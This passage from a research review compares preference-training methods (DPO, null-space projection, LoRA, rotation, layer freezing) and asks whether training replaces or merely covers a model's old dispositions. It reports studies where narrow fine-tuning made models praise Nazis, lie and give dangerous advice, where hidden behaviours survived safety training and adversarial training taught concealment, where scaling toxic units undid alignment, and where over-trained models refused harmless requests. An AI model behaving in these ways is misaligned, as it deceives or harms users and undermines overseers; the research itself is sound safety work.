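The main experiments used two such gradients, one computed from 200 examples of helpfulness and the other from 200 examples of truthfulness. OGPSA therefore holds only two average losses steady in a network with billions of weights, whereas NSPO is meant to hold every matrix's outputs steady on every protected token. OGPSA's looser constraint leaves room to change answers to ordinary prompts, but it also protects less. It is valid only near the current weights, so the gradients need to be recomputed during training. On Qwen2.5-7B, DPO lowered accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 3.3% to 1.6%. With OGPSA, accuracy was 3.4% when the gradients were recomputed every five steps, but 1.5% when they were computed only once.

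The table shows results for DPO on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. The safety column gives the score on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests. A higher score is safer.

| Training | Safety | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Ordinary DPO | 97.7 | 41.2 | 66.2 |
| DPO with LoRA | 87.4 | 59.0 | 69.6 |
| DPO, averaged with the starting model | 73.2 | 63.4 | 70.4 |
| DPO with 10,000 general examples | 57.3 | 64.5 | 71.4 |
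| DPO with OGPSA | 85.9 | 63.8 | 71.6 |

OGPSA prevented most of the 26-point loss in instruction following but lost a little over a quarter of the safety gain. LoRA is the most useful comparison because it reached nearly the same safety score. OGPSA scored 4.8 points higher than LoRA on IFEval and 1.9 points higher on MMLU. However, LoRA was safer on another test, WildChat (43.8 against 38.4), so the two methods aren't exactly matched on safety.

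The headline result is harder to interpret because most of the improvement comes from one test, SimpleQA. After SFT followed by DPO, OGPSA raised the "average gain" from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. This figure averages the percentage change on ten tests, so a small change on a test with a very low starting score has a large effect. The untrained models get only 2% to 3% right on SimpleQA, which accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement on Qwen. On Llama it accounts for more than the whole improvement, because results on the other nine tests got slightly worse overall.

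### Steering, small adapters and rotations

*DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a null-space constraint to the model's activations while it runs. It nudges them toward safer answers, but first removes the part of each nudge that lies along the main directions used by harmless prompts. On Vicuna-7B, a reward model's average score for the answers rose from 0.14 to 1.23, and a judge's rating of overall quality rose from 5.4 to 6.2 out of 10. The main measures of retained ability are word overlap with reference answers and variety of phrasing, which are weak tests of mathematics or factual knowledge. The weights don't change, so the model reverts to its original behavior as soon as the nudging stops.

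LoRA might protect directions in the weights without an explicit constraint. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three models on 4,000 attempts to elicit harmful answers, using either LoRA or all the weights. After SFT on refusals, attacks on Llama3.1-8B succeeded less than 1% of the time with either method, down from 18%. But the model's MMLU score fell from 54.5 to 9.3 with full training and only to 53.5 with LoRA. Lost knowledge alone doesn't explain the 9.3, because guessing on a four-choice test gives 25. Mou and colleagues found that fully trained models often refused harmless requests.

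With DPO, LoRA preserved capabilities better than full training but improved safety less. On Qwen2.5-7B, full training cut successful attacks from 40% to 16% and lowered the score on a hard mathematics test from 71.2 to 66.4. LoRA cut attacks only to 29%, with no loss in mathematics. Full training with general data mixed in cut attacks to 30%, almost the same as LoRA, but lowered the mathematics score to 69.2.

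Mou and colleagues explain LoRA's success by comparing the eight strongest input directions of each weight change with the eight strongest of the original matrix. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest similarity was usually below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training. But two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.016, so almost any small update would be expected to have a low value. The original matrix's strongest directions are the ones it amplifies most. The null-space condition concerns the directions that ordinary text uses, which may not be the same ones.

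Training can also be constrained to keep the angles between weight vectors fixed. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, suspected that DPO harms a model by making its weight vectors point in similar directions. Their method, RoPO, therefore rotates all the weight vectors in a matrix together and lets only their lengths change separately. It trains 0.015% of the parameters, all in the attention part of the layers.

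Keeping the angles between weight vectors fixed doesn't guarantee that a model's behaviour stays the same. Rotating the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 90 degrees keeps them at right angles but changes their response to almost every input. The case for RoPO therefore rests on experiments. Yang and colleagues first trained Llama-3-8B on eight commonsense tests, then gave it SFT and preference training on general instructions. They used AlpacaEval 2 to measure what the model learned from this later training.

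| Preference method | AlpacaEval 2 | Average on the old tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (commonsense training only) | 3.4% | 85.0% |
| DPO | 11.6% | 83.8% |
| DPO with LoRA | 9.4% | 85.0% |
| RoPO | 13.7% | 85.4% |

LoRA forgot less than full DPO but also learned less, while RoPO learned the most and forgot nothing. In a separate test with preferences about mathematics, RoPO and DPO both scored 77.3% on GSM8K, and accuracy on ARC, a science test, fell by 0.2 points with RoPO and 1.7 with DPO. Both drops are small, so there was little forgetting for RoPO to prevent. Yang and colleagues also didn't measure forgetting with a similar adapter that lacks the rotation constraint, so the benefit may come from training so few parameters.

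### Freezing single weights

Guarded Freezing, the method in Aguilar's study, protects individual weights. For transformers it freezes attention and then the feed-forward weights whose changes would disturb the network most. A change δ to the weight that connects input j to output i alters that output by δxⱼ, so the score for the weight is

(average of xⱼ² on ordinary text) × rᵢ²

where rᵢ measures how strongly the following steps amplify output i. This is a coarser version of the null-space idea. With the protected input (1, 0), it freezes the first weight and frees the second, as before. With the protected input (1, 1), the null space still allows changes such as (1, −1), where the two effects cancel. Looked at singly, both weights matter equally, and freezing either one doesn't make changes to the other safe.

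In the experiment with invented facts, choosing weights by this score gave 50.2% accuracy on the worst old task, while scores from pruning research gave 42.9% and 45.8%. Fisher values, which EWC uses to measure importance, gave 51.1%, and Aguilar found no statistically significant difference between the two methods on any of six models after training of the standard length. The new score does take less compute, because it needs no gradients. Fitting it to random tokens instead of real text made no detectable difference, which is odd if the score works by identifying which weights particular abilities depend on.

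The learning rate changes the picture considerably. The table shows accuracy on the worst old task for Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 57.7% before training.

| What is frozen | Rate 0.0001 | Rate 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.3% | 40.5% |
| Attention | 35.6% | 48.9% |
| Attention and random weights | 42.6% | 51.8% |
| Attention and chosen weights | 50.2% | 54.6% |

Halving the learning rate with nothing frozen preserved more than freezing attention did at the higher rate, and the model still learned 99% of the new facts. At the lower rate, the benefit of choosing weights carefully fell from 7.6 points to 2.8. Across 15 combinations of model, learning rate and number format, that benefit was between a fifth and a half of the loss that remained after freezing attention. Careful selection therefore helps most when training does a lot of damage.

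The bfloat16 number format discards very small updates, which freezes some weights by accident. Aguilar estimates that typical updates are lost for 35% of the model's feed-forward weights at the higher learning rate and 63% at the lower one. Most of the experiments avoided this problem by rounding updates up or down at random, so that small updates still take effect on average.

The choice of rounding can reverse which method does better. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, LoRA retained 57.2% on the worst old task, while Guarded Freezing retained 52.4% with random rounding and 62.5% with ordinary rounding. A study that compares frozen with unfrozen layers in bfloat16 could have the same problem, particularly if the two versions use different learning rates.

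### The right place, or less movement?

If freezing layers helps only because the weights change less, a lower learning rate or a smaller adapter should work as well. A LoRA run can seem to protect old abilities because it learned less. In one of Aguilar's runs on Qwen3-0.6B, LoRA kept 44.4% accuracy on the worst old task, almost the same as before training, but learned only 70.5% of the new facts. In a run where it learned 98.9% of them, it kept 38.4%. Guarded Freezing learned nearly as many (97.3%) and kept 44.8%.

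How far the weights move is a poor guide to how much a model forgets. Mou and colleagues found that LoRA changed the weights of most layers more than full training did, although it preserved abilities better. Niu and colleagues also report that NSPO moved the weights further than the same training without projection, but their evidence is weaker because it comes from a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, and t-SNE doesn't preserve distances.

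Changes in the model's internal activity fit the results better. LoRA refusal training shifted the vectors less than full training did on harmless prompts and more on attacks. This agrees with the earlier finding that, at the same training loss, higher learning rates moved features further and lowered general scores. But activity on ordinary text is close to what ability tests measure, so we would expect the two to change together. A measure that developers could take on the preference data alone would be more useful for predicting forgetting.

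The choice of which single weights to protect does matter, since Aguilar's chosen set beat a random set of the same size, but this doesn't show that whole layers are a sensible unit to protect. In the closest comparison, each version froze attention and half of the feed-forward weights in Qwen3-1.7B. Freezing randomly chosen whole matrices retained 47.4%, about the same as freezing random single weights (47.1%), while freezing chosen single weights retained 51.8%. All the versions learned about 99% of the facts. However, the comparison didn't test freezing carefully chosen matrices, and learning facts is a different task from learning preferences.

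None of the main comparisons in these studies is between projection, rotation or single-weight freezing and freezing whole layers at an equal gain in preferred answers. When the goal is refusal of harmful requests, the evidence for protecting directions is stronger than the evidence for freezing layers, because NSPO and OGPSA were tested on a range of abilities and most of the layer experiments weren't. For values that show up in everyday answers, a strict null-space method may protect the behaviour that training is meant to change. OGPSA and layer freezing both allow such changes, but OGPSA was tested mainly on safety, so it's unclear which would do less damage.

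## Does preference training replace old dispositions or cover them?

A model that gives better answers after preference training may have lost its old dispositions, or it may still have them, suppressed by a correction that can fail or wear off. Most of the evidence comes from models trained in every layer. That evidence comes first because if training every layer also leaves old dispositions in place, the problem isn't specific to freezing layers.

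### Three routes to the same behaviour

Suppose a model's tendency to flatter is r·d + c, where d is an internal signal that the user would like praise, r is how strongly later weights turn that signal into flattery, and c is a correction that training may add. Before preference training, d and r are 1 and c is 0, so the tendency is 1. Training can bring it to 0 in at least three ways.

| | Covered | Disconnected | Erased |
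|---|---|---|---|
| Signal d | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Link r | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correction c | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flattery on prompts like the training data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flattery where the correction doesn't activate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flattery after unrelated training halves the correction | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

We can't tell these models apart by their win rates on familiar prompts. Only the covered model still has the disposition to flatter. The disconnected model can still recognise that a user wants praise, an ability it may need for other purposes, but it no longer responds with flattery.

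### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that alignment only teaches it which formats to use with people. To test this, they trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model with SFT on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

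Only 13 of the training examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests, and the model learned what a refusal looks like without reliably recognising when to give one. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit.

For more direct evidence, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had an aligned model write an answer and checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The largest differences came early in the answer, often at words such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". They also found that a system prompt and three example answers could make some base models perform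 as well as tuned ones, without changing the weights.

This measure can miss a large change in disposition, because the base model is given the aligned model's preceding words at each step. Suppose a base model starts its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 5% of the time, and the aligned version does so 95% of the time. Once a reply has begun with "I cannot", both models may continue it the same way. Only one or two tokens in a hundred would then count as different, although the model has gone from nearly always helping to nearly always refusing.

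The hypothesis has also drawn criticism as an account of abilities. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that scores on mathematics, coding and other tasks kept rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, following a power law. For mathematics, a handful of examples taught the style of an answer, but much of the possible improvement required more examples. The paper calls the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that the earlier experiments show that superficial methods can align a model to some degree, but don't measure how much of ordinary alignment is superficial.

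Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, attribute part of the dispute to vague terms. They define a task's complexity, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to the model's weights. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. No one can compute the true minimum, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper limit. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. Reaching a pretrained model's best performance could take megabytes or gigabytes, while post-trained models needed far less. So post-training can make an ability much easier to reach even if the pretrained model already had it.

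However, a short program doesn't imply a shallow change of values. An instruction to refuse every request is only a few words long, but that doesn't determine whether the old behaviour will return.

### DPO and toxicity in GPT-2

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, before and after DPO. Each feed-forward unit has a key, which determines how strongly the unit responds to the residual stream, and a value vector, which the unit adds to the stream in proportion to that response. They trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and picked the 128 value vectors closest to its direction. Many of these promoted swear words or insults. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer's activity lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

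DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts lowered the score to 0.208, but it barely changed the toxic value vectors or the other weights. The cosine similarity between old and new weights, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, was above 0.99 throughout. Lee and colleagues found that small changes across many layers had together shifted the residual stream so that it activated the toxic units less.

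Suppose a simplified unit responds only when the product of its key and the stream exceeds 1, and then adds its value vector multiplied by the excess. If the product is 1.4, the unit adds 0.4 times the vector. If training elsewhere in the model lowers the product to 0.9, the unit adds nothing, even though its own key and value vector haven't changed.

To undo the alignment, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven toxic units by ten. Toxicity went back up to 0.458 with no loss of fluency, so the model had clearly kept the means of producing toxic text. But in the simplified unit, a tenfold key raises the product from 0.9 to 9, so the unit adds 8 times its vector, compared with 0.4 times originally. The experiment therefore doesn't reverse what DPO did, and it can't show that DPO worked mainly by making these units less active.

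*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested that claim more directly. The researchers took the model from before DPO, set its 256 most toxic units to their average activity after DPO, and left every other unit unchanged. The table shows toxicity scores.

| Model | Before DPO | Toxic units changed | After DPO | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
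| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

Suppressing the toxic units explains at most a quarter of the effect. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) similarly reports that amplifying toxic vectors quickly raised toxicity, but suppressing them lowered it by less than 0.08.

Yang and colleagues found the rest of the effect spread over all the feed-forward units. Slightly more than half had moved away from the toxic direction and the others had moved toward it, leaving a net reduction. When they copied only the changes that moved away from toxicity into the original model, they got between 85% and 121% of DPO's effect. This selection favors a large effect because it leaves out every unit that moved toward toxicity. Copying only these changes also made the models slightly worse at continuing Wikipedia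 sentences, which DPO hardly did.

The two studies give different mechanisms, but both found that DPO left the value vectors almost unchanged. That alone doesn't show that the old disposition is still there, because small changes to millions of weights can add up to a large change in behaviour. A model whose toxic units were disconnected would also have nearly the same weights as one whose toxicity was only covered.

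### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small models whose abilities they could control. They trained one model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a, then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that often or always had exactly one more b than a. The model could get these right by counting the a's and adding one. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an old ability a "wrapper". After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the original counting.

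Fine-tuning can also change the underlying computation. A higher learning rate did this in a related hand-built model when the training strings didn't allow the shortcut.

They also trained models to write children's stories, some with plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop using twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The comparison model had seen no twists in pretraining. The table shows one fine-tuned model that wrote as few twists as the comparison model at the start of the last stage.

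| Share of stories with a twist | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists learned, then suppressed | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists never learned | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The two models behaved alike at the start, but twists came back faster in the one that had previously learned to write them. The sample may be small, since nearly all the percentages Jain and colleagues report are multiples of one sixteenth, as they would be with 16 stories per test. Some of the other models still put twists in at least half of their stories before the retraining, so retraining had less to bring back.

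Fast relearning shows that an ability survived, but not that the tendency to use it did. In the flattery example, retraining can restore the disconnected model by raising a single link from 0 to 1, whereas the erased model would have to learn the signal again.

### Do language models resist alignment?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, as a stretched spring returns to its original length. Their theory treats a language model as a data compressor, since better prediction allows shorter codes. It implies that further training worsens a model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining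 data.

The theorem assumes that the model learns all the datasets together. In practice, developers train on them in sequence, and sequential training made the digit network in the section on consolidation forget its oldest digits.

In the first of two kinds of experiment, Ji and colleagues saved a model at three points during SFT, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers and later versions on earlier versions' answers. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096. However, the two directions used different texts, and the earlier versions' answers may be easier to predict. Returning to an earlier point in SFT also differs from returning to the pretrained model.

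The second experiment measured what they call rebound. They trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples had higher scores at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. In Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial fall was faster in the larger models. It was also faster in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more data, from 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

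These results fit the theory, but they could have another explanation. The safe and unsafe examples come from the same dataset, so a model with more safe training also knows the task better and may need fewer unsafe examples to reverse its answers. Larger models may also learn any new behaviour faster. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test whether models also revert when the further training is unrelated to safety. Ji and colleagues say cost kept them from testing the effect systematically throughout pretraining and alignment.

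### Which training stage sets a model's values?

Preference training may affect a model's values less than its name suggests. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked Llama-3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through training. At each checkpoint, the models answered 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

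SFT quickly changed these stances. Training on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38 in the smallest Llama model, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Each shift was toward the most common stance in the dataset, as 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Both datasets are mainly used to teach models to follow instructions.

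Bhatia and colleagues then applied three preference methods with two standard datasets. DPO changed no stance in their main table by more than 0.13. SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model, raised supportive answers on climate change by 0.27, and PPO raised them by 0.20. Bhatia and colleagues concluded that the stances hardly moved, but the SimPO and PPO changes are both larger than the change from Alpaca that they count as an effect of SFT.

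They attribute the small changes to the data, since the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets usually take similar positions and differ mainly in style. When they built pairs with opposite positions, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 if the supportive answers were preferred, but moved the model only part of the way toward opposing it if the opposing answers were preferred. PPO still had almost no effect, probably because of its KL penalty, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes.

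Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* has similar evidence from much larger models. The researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only SFT, then compared them with the released versions. The results were very similar on moral dilemmas, refusals, cheating in coding tasks and other tests. Google DeepMind doesn't extend the claim to other model families. In models like these, freezing some layers during preference training might leave values unchanged simply because training all the layers wouldn't have changed them either.

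DPO also seems to preserve earlier preferences more than further SFT does. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B on different mixtures of the majority opinions of US Democrats and Republicans. When they then trained the copies on balanced data, a second round of SFT brought every copy back to near neutrality, while DPO left them close to where the first round had put them.

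### Do dispositions from pretraining survive?

Three studies from 2026 examine what models learn before post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, models trained on extra text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for ordinary models after identical post-training. But a model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI also gave misaligned answers less often than the ordinary models after post-training. The paper suggests that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target. A disposition from pretraining can therefore affect the final model without simply persisting.

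*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) studied one value, compassion for animals, which researchers had instilled between pretraining and post-training. Later training in helpfulness weakened this value, while training in coding preserved it. This difference held with two datasets and two training methods, and it carried over to every language tested.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the internal activity of base and instruction-tuned models from seven families. Pretraining alone produced separate directions for five kinds of moral concern. Post-training strengthened or weakened some of them, in ways that differed between families, but didn't create them. A direction for cruelty, for example, lets a model recognise cruelty, which both kind and cruel models would need to do.

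### How to test for a changed disposition

Researchers have three main ways to test whether preference training replaced a model's old disposition or only covered it. They can put the model in situations unlike those in its training, train it on something unrelated to see whether the old behaviour returns, or compare its internal activity before and after preference training.

Testing a model in varied situations can reveal a correction that activates only on familiar prompts, but no set of situations is complete. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that a model's outputs in a sample of conditions can't show for certain which dispositions produced them. It cites experiments from 2024 in which hidden behaviours survived SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and adversarial training sometimes taught the model to hide the behaviour better. A failure in a new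 situation also doesn't always mean that an old disposition survived. A model that is honest in simple conversations may mislead someone in a complex task because it didn't notice that honesty was at stake.

A model's preferences can also show up in its answers to questions on other subjects. Liu and colleagues had their opinionated models answer questions unrelated to opinions, from tests such as GSM8K, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models' political and other preferences shifted toward those of the model that had supplied the answers.

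Unrelated training can expose a weak correction, but the result depends on the training data. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, compassion would have looked durable after training on coding data and fragile after training on helpfulness data. The test also needs a comparison model that never had the old disposition, like the one that never learned plot twists. Otherwise, a drop in the new behaviour could just mean that further training weakens any recently learned behaviour, including a real change of values.

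Liu and colleagues came close to such a test by comparing models with the same final preference but different training histories. The table covers models that ended up closer to Democratic opinions after two or three stages of training. It shows how often they switched from a Democratic to a Republican answer when prompted to, or after further training on Republican answers.

| First preference | Prompt, two stages | Prompt, three stages | Training, two stages | Training, three stages |
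|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 14% | 11% | 26% | 28% |
| Neutral | 39% | 54% | 29% | 41% |
| Republican | 2% | 6% | 37% | 83% |

The models that started out Republican were the hardest to sway with a prompt and the easiest to change back with further training, so their old preference had left a trace that the prompts didn't reveal. The pattern was weaker in models that ended up Republican. After two stages, those that had been Democratic switched about as often under further training as those that had been neutral (35% and 36%), though after three stages they switched more often (62% and 44%). Because the further training taught the old answers directly, it measures how easily a model relearns a preference, not whether the preference returns by itself.

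Comparing a model's internal activity before and after training doesn't depend on finding the right prompt. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activity so clearly that simple tools can reveal the subject. But neither a visible change nor a surviving signal shows whether the old tendency remains. In the flattery example, a probe would find d in both the covered and the disconnected model. *Functional Emotion Without Character* therefore recommends altering the signal and observing the effect. The alteration has to stay within the model's normal range, because a strong enough one, like the tenfold keys in GPT-2, can produce behaviour that the model would never show on its own.

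### What changes when some layers are frozen?

Preference training limited to some layers can arguably only cover old dispositions. If the frozen layers hold the signals behind an unwanted tendency, training can't remove those signals at their source. It can only add something before or after them. Zhu and colleagues' new bottom layer is the clearest case, because setting its strength to zero restores the earlier model exactly, with all its dispositions.

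But a model can lose a tendency and keep the means to represent it. In the flattery example, a developer could freeze the layers that compute d and train only the later weights that contain r. If r fell to zero, the model would stop flattering in every situation, and there would be no correction to wear off. Training early layers could have a similar effect by changing which units activate in the frozen later layers, much as DPO did in GPT-2. A developer could restore the old model by putting back the original layers, but that wouldn't show that the tendency had survived training, because loading the old weights also undoes full training.

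Full training doesn't seem to erase the old signals either. DPO barely changed the toxic value vectors in GPT-2 even though they weren't frozen, so freezing them would have made little difference to those vectors. Erasing them might also be undesirable, because a model that can't represent toxicity would lose the ability to recognise it in a user's message.

A better reason to expect a difference is that DPO's effect on toxicity was spread across many layers. If a lasting change needs small adjustments in many layers, a model with only a few trainable layers may have to make one large adjustment instead, which might work only on prompts like the training data. Training only late layers could have this problem because the correction would come after most of the old computation. The change could also generalise widely, since narrow training sometimes changes behaviour far outside its subject,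 an effect known as emergent misalignment. Lee and colleagues asked what would happen if alignment updated only the late layers, but left the question for future work.

The main experiments on layer-restricted preference training don't settle whether it replaces old dispositions or covers them. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues checked whether old dispositions returned after unrelated training, or compared restricted and full training in situations chosen to be unlike the preference data. Chen and colleagues switched off adapters in different parts of the network, which shows where a trained change has its effect but not whether the old disposition remains.

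A direct test would start with two copies of a model that has a known unwanted tendency. Preference training would change all the layers in one copy and only some in the other, until both showed the tendency equally rarely on familiar prompts. Both copies, and a third model that never had the tendency, would then go through the same unrelated training. If the tendency returned faster in the copy with frozen layers, freezing them would have made the change more superficial. If it returned equally fast in both, the weakness would lie in preference training itself.

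## Can training one layer change dispositions broadly?

A small change to one layer can alter a model's behavior on subjects far from its training data. In the clearest cases, which are harmful, researchers trained a model on a narrow set of bad examples and it then behaved badly on unrelated questions. A change in disposition therefore isn't superficial just because few layers were trained. But these experiments seem to work largely by strengthening characters the model could already imitate, so they are weaker evidence about whether training can give a model values it lacks.

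### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect, known as emergent misalignment, in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). Models trained on secure answers to the same requests didn't do this, and neither did models trained on the flawed answers when users had asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

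Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it can't consist only of undoing that training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers produced it too. A reward is just a number and carries far less information than an example answer, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training draws on something the model already represents.

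*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Stopping training early avoided it in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the trained task.

### One adapter on one weight matrix

Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the simplest setting that produces emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues report that Turner's team produced it with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix. They also report that models in that study with as few as 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of answers stayed coherent, but they don't tie those rates to the single adapter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training one rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice.

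At rank 1, an adapter's two thin matrices are just two vectors, a and b. For an input x, the adapter adds

(a · x) b

to the matrix's output. On a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that is 8,192 trainable numbers. If a · x is 2 for a question about money and 1.5 for a question about history, the adapter adds 2b to one and 1.5b to the other. It can only push the output along one fixed direction, by different amounts. The frozen layers above turn that push into particular answers about money or history, using what they learned before. A one-layer change can therefore be broad if later layers already respond to the direction in many contexts.

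Lowering the adapter's rank can even make the effect broader. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of different ranks, then asked it questions unrelated to code.

| Adapter rank | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 92% |
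| 64 | 1.3% | 93% |

Training all the weights gave about 0.3%. Drake and Eberstadt argue that training a small adapter can't produce a specialised solution for writing flawed code, so it makes the whole model more like a malicious character, which also helps with the task. Training with a larger update can produce the narrow skill without this broader change.

If freezing layers has a similar effect, preference training limited to a few layers could produce changes that are too broad instead of too shallow. But this experiment put adapters at every depth and varied only their rank. The pattern also didn't appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, where misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Training all the weights of the 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice instead of code made about 22% of its answers misaligned.

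### Do misaligned models share a direction?

Soligo and colleagues (2025) recorded a misaligned model's internal activity during good and bad answers and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the resulting direction to an ordinary model's activity made the model misaligned, and removing the direction from several misaligned models made them less misaligned. Directions from models trained on different data were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

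Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that this similarity depends on the format of the data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the average similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.3%.

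They also found that harmful training did less damage on test prompts that were less similar to the training prompts. Before the training, they measured how far the original model's activity on each test prompt was from its average activity on the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, this distance had an average correlation of −0.73 with how harmful the later answers were. Models that were only told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. So harmful fine-tuning changes conduct widely but unevenly, and describing it as a switch to an evil character doesn't account for this unevenness.

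In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the parts of the network that produce the effect. They trained three copies of the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on different kinds of bad advice, with adapters on the attention and feed-forward matrices. In each copy, they replaced the output of five attention heads with the original model's output. All five heads were in layers 17 to 22, counting from zero, and three of them were the same in every copy.

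| Training data | Misaligned answers | Five chosen heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed at least as coherent. The test used only nine prompts, but the difference from random heads in the same layers was clear for all three copies. Much of the bad conduct evidently passes through a few heads in the middle and later layers. Like activation patching, this test doesn't show which layers training had to change.

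### Persona vectors and persona features

Researchers can also find the direction for a trait without first training a model to have it. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced an automated way to do this, which they call extracting a persona vector. The model answers the same questions under instructions to show a trait, such as flattery, and under instructions to avoid it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses the same approach for 53 traits. The vector at layer ℓ is

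v = (average of h over answers with the trait) − (average of h over answers without it)

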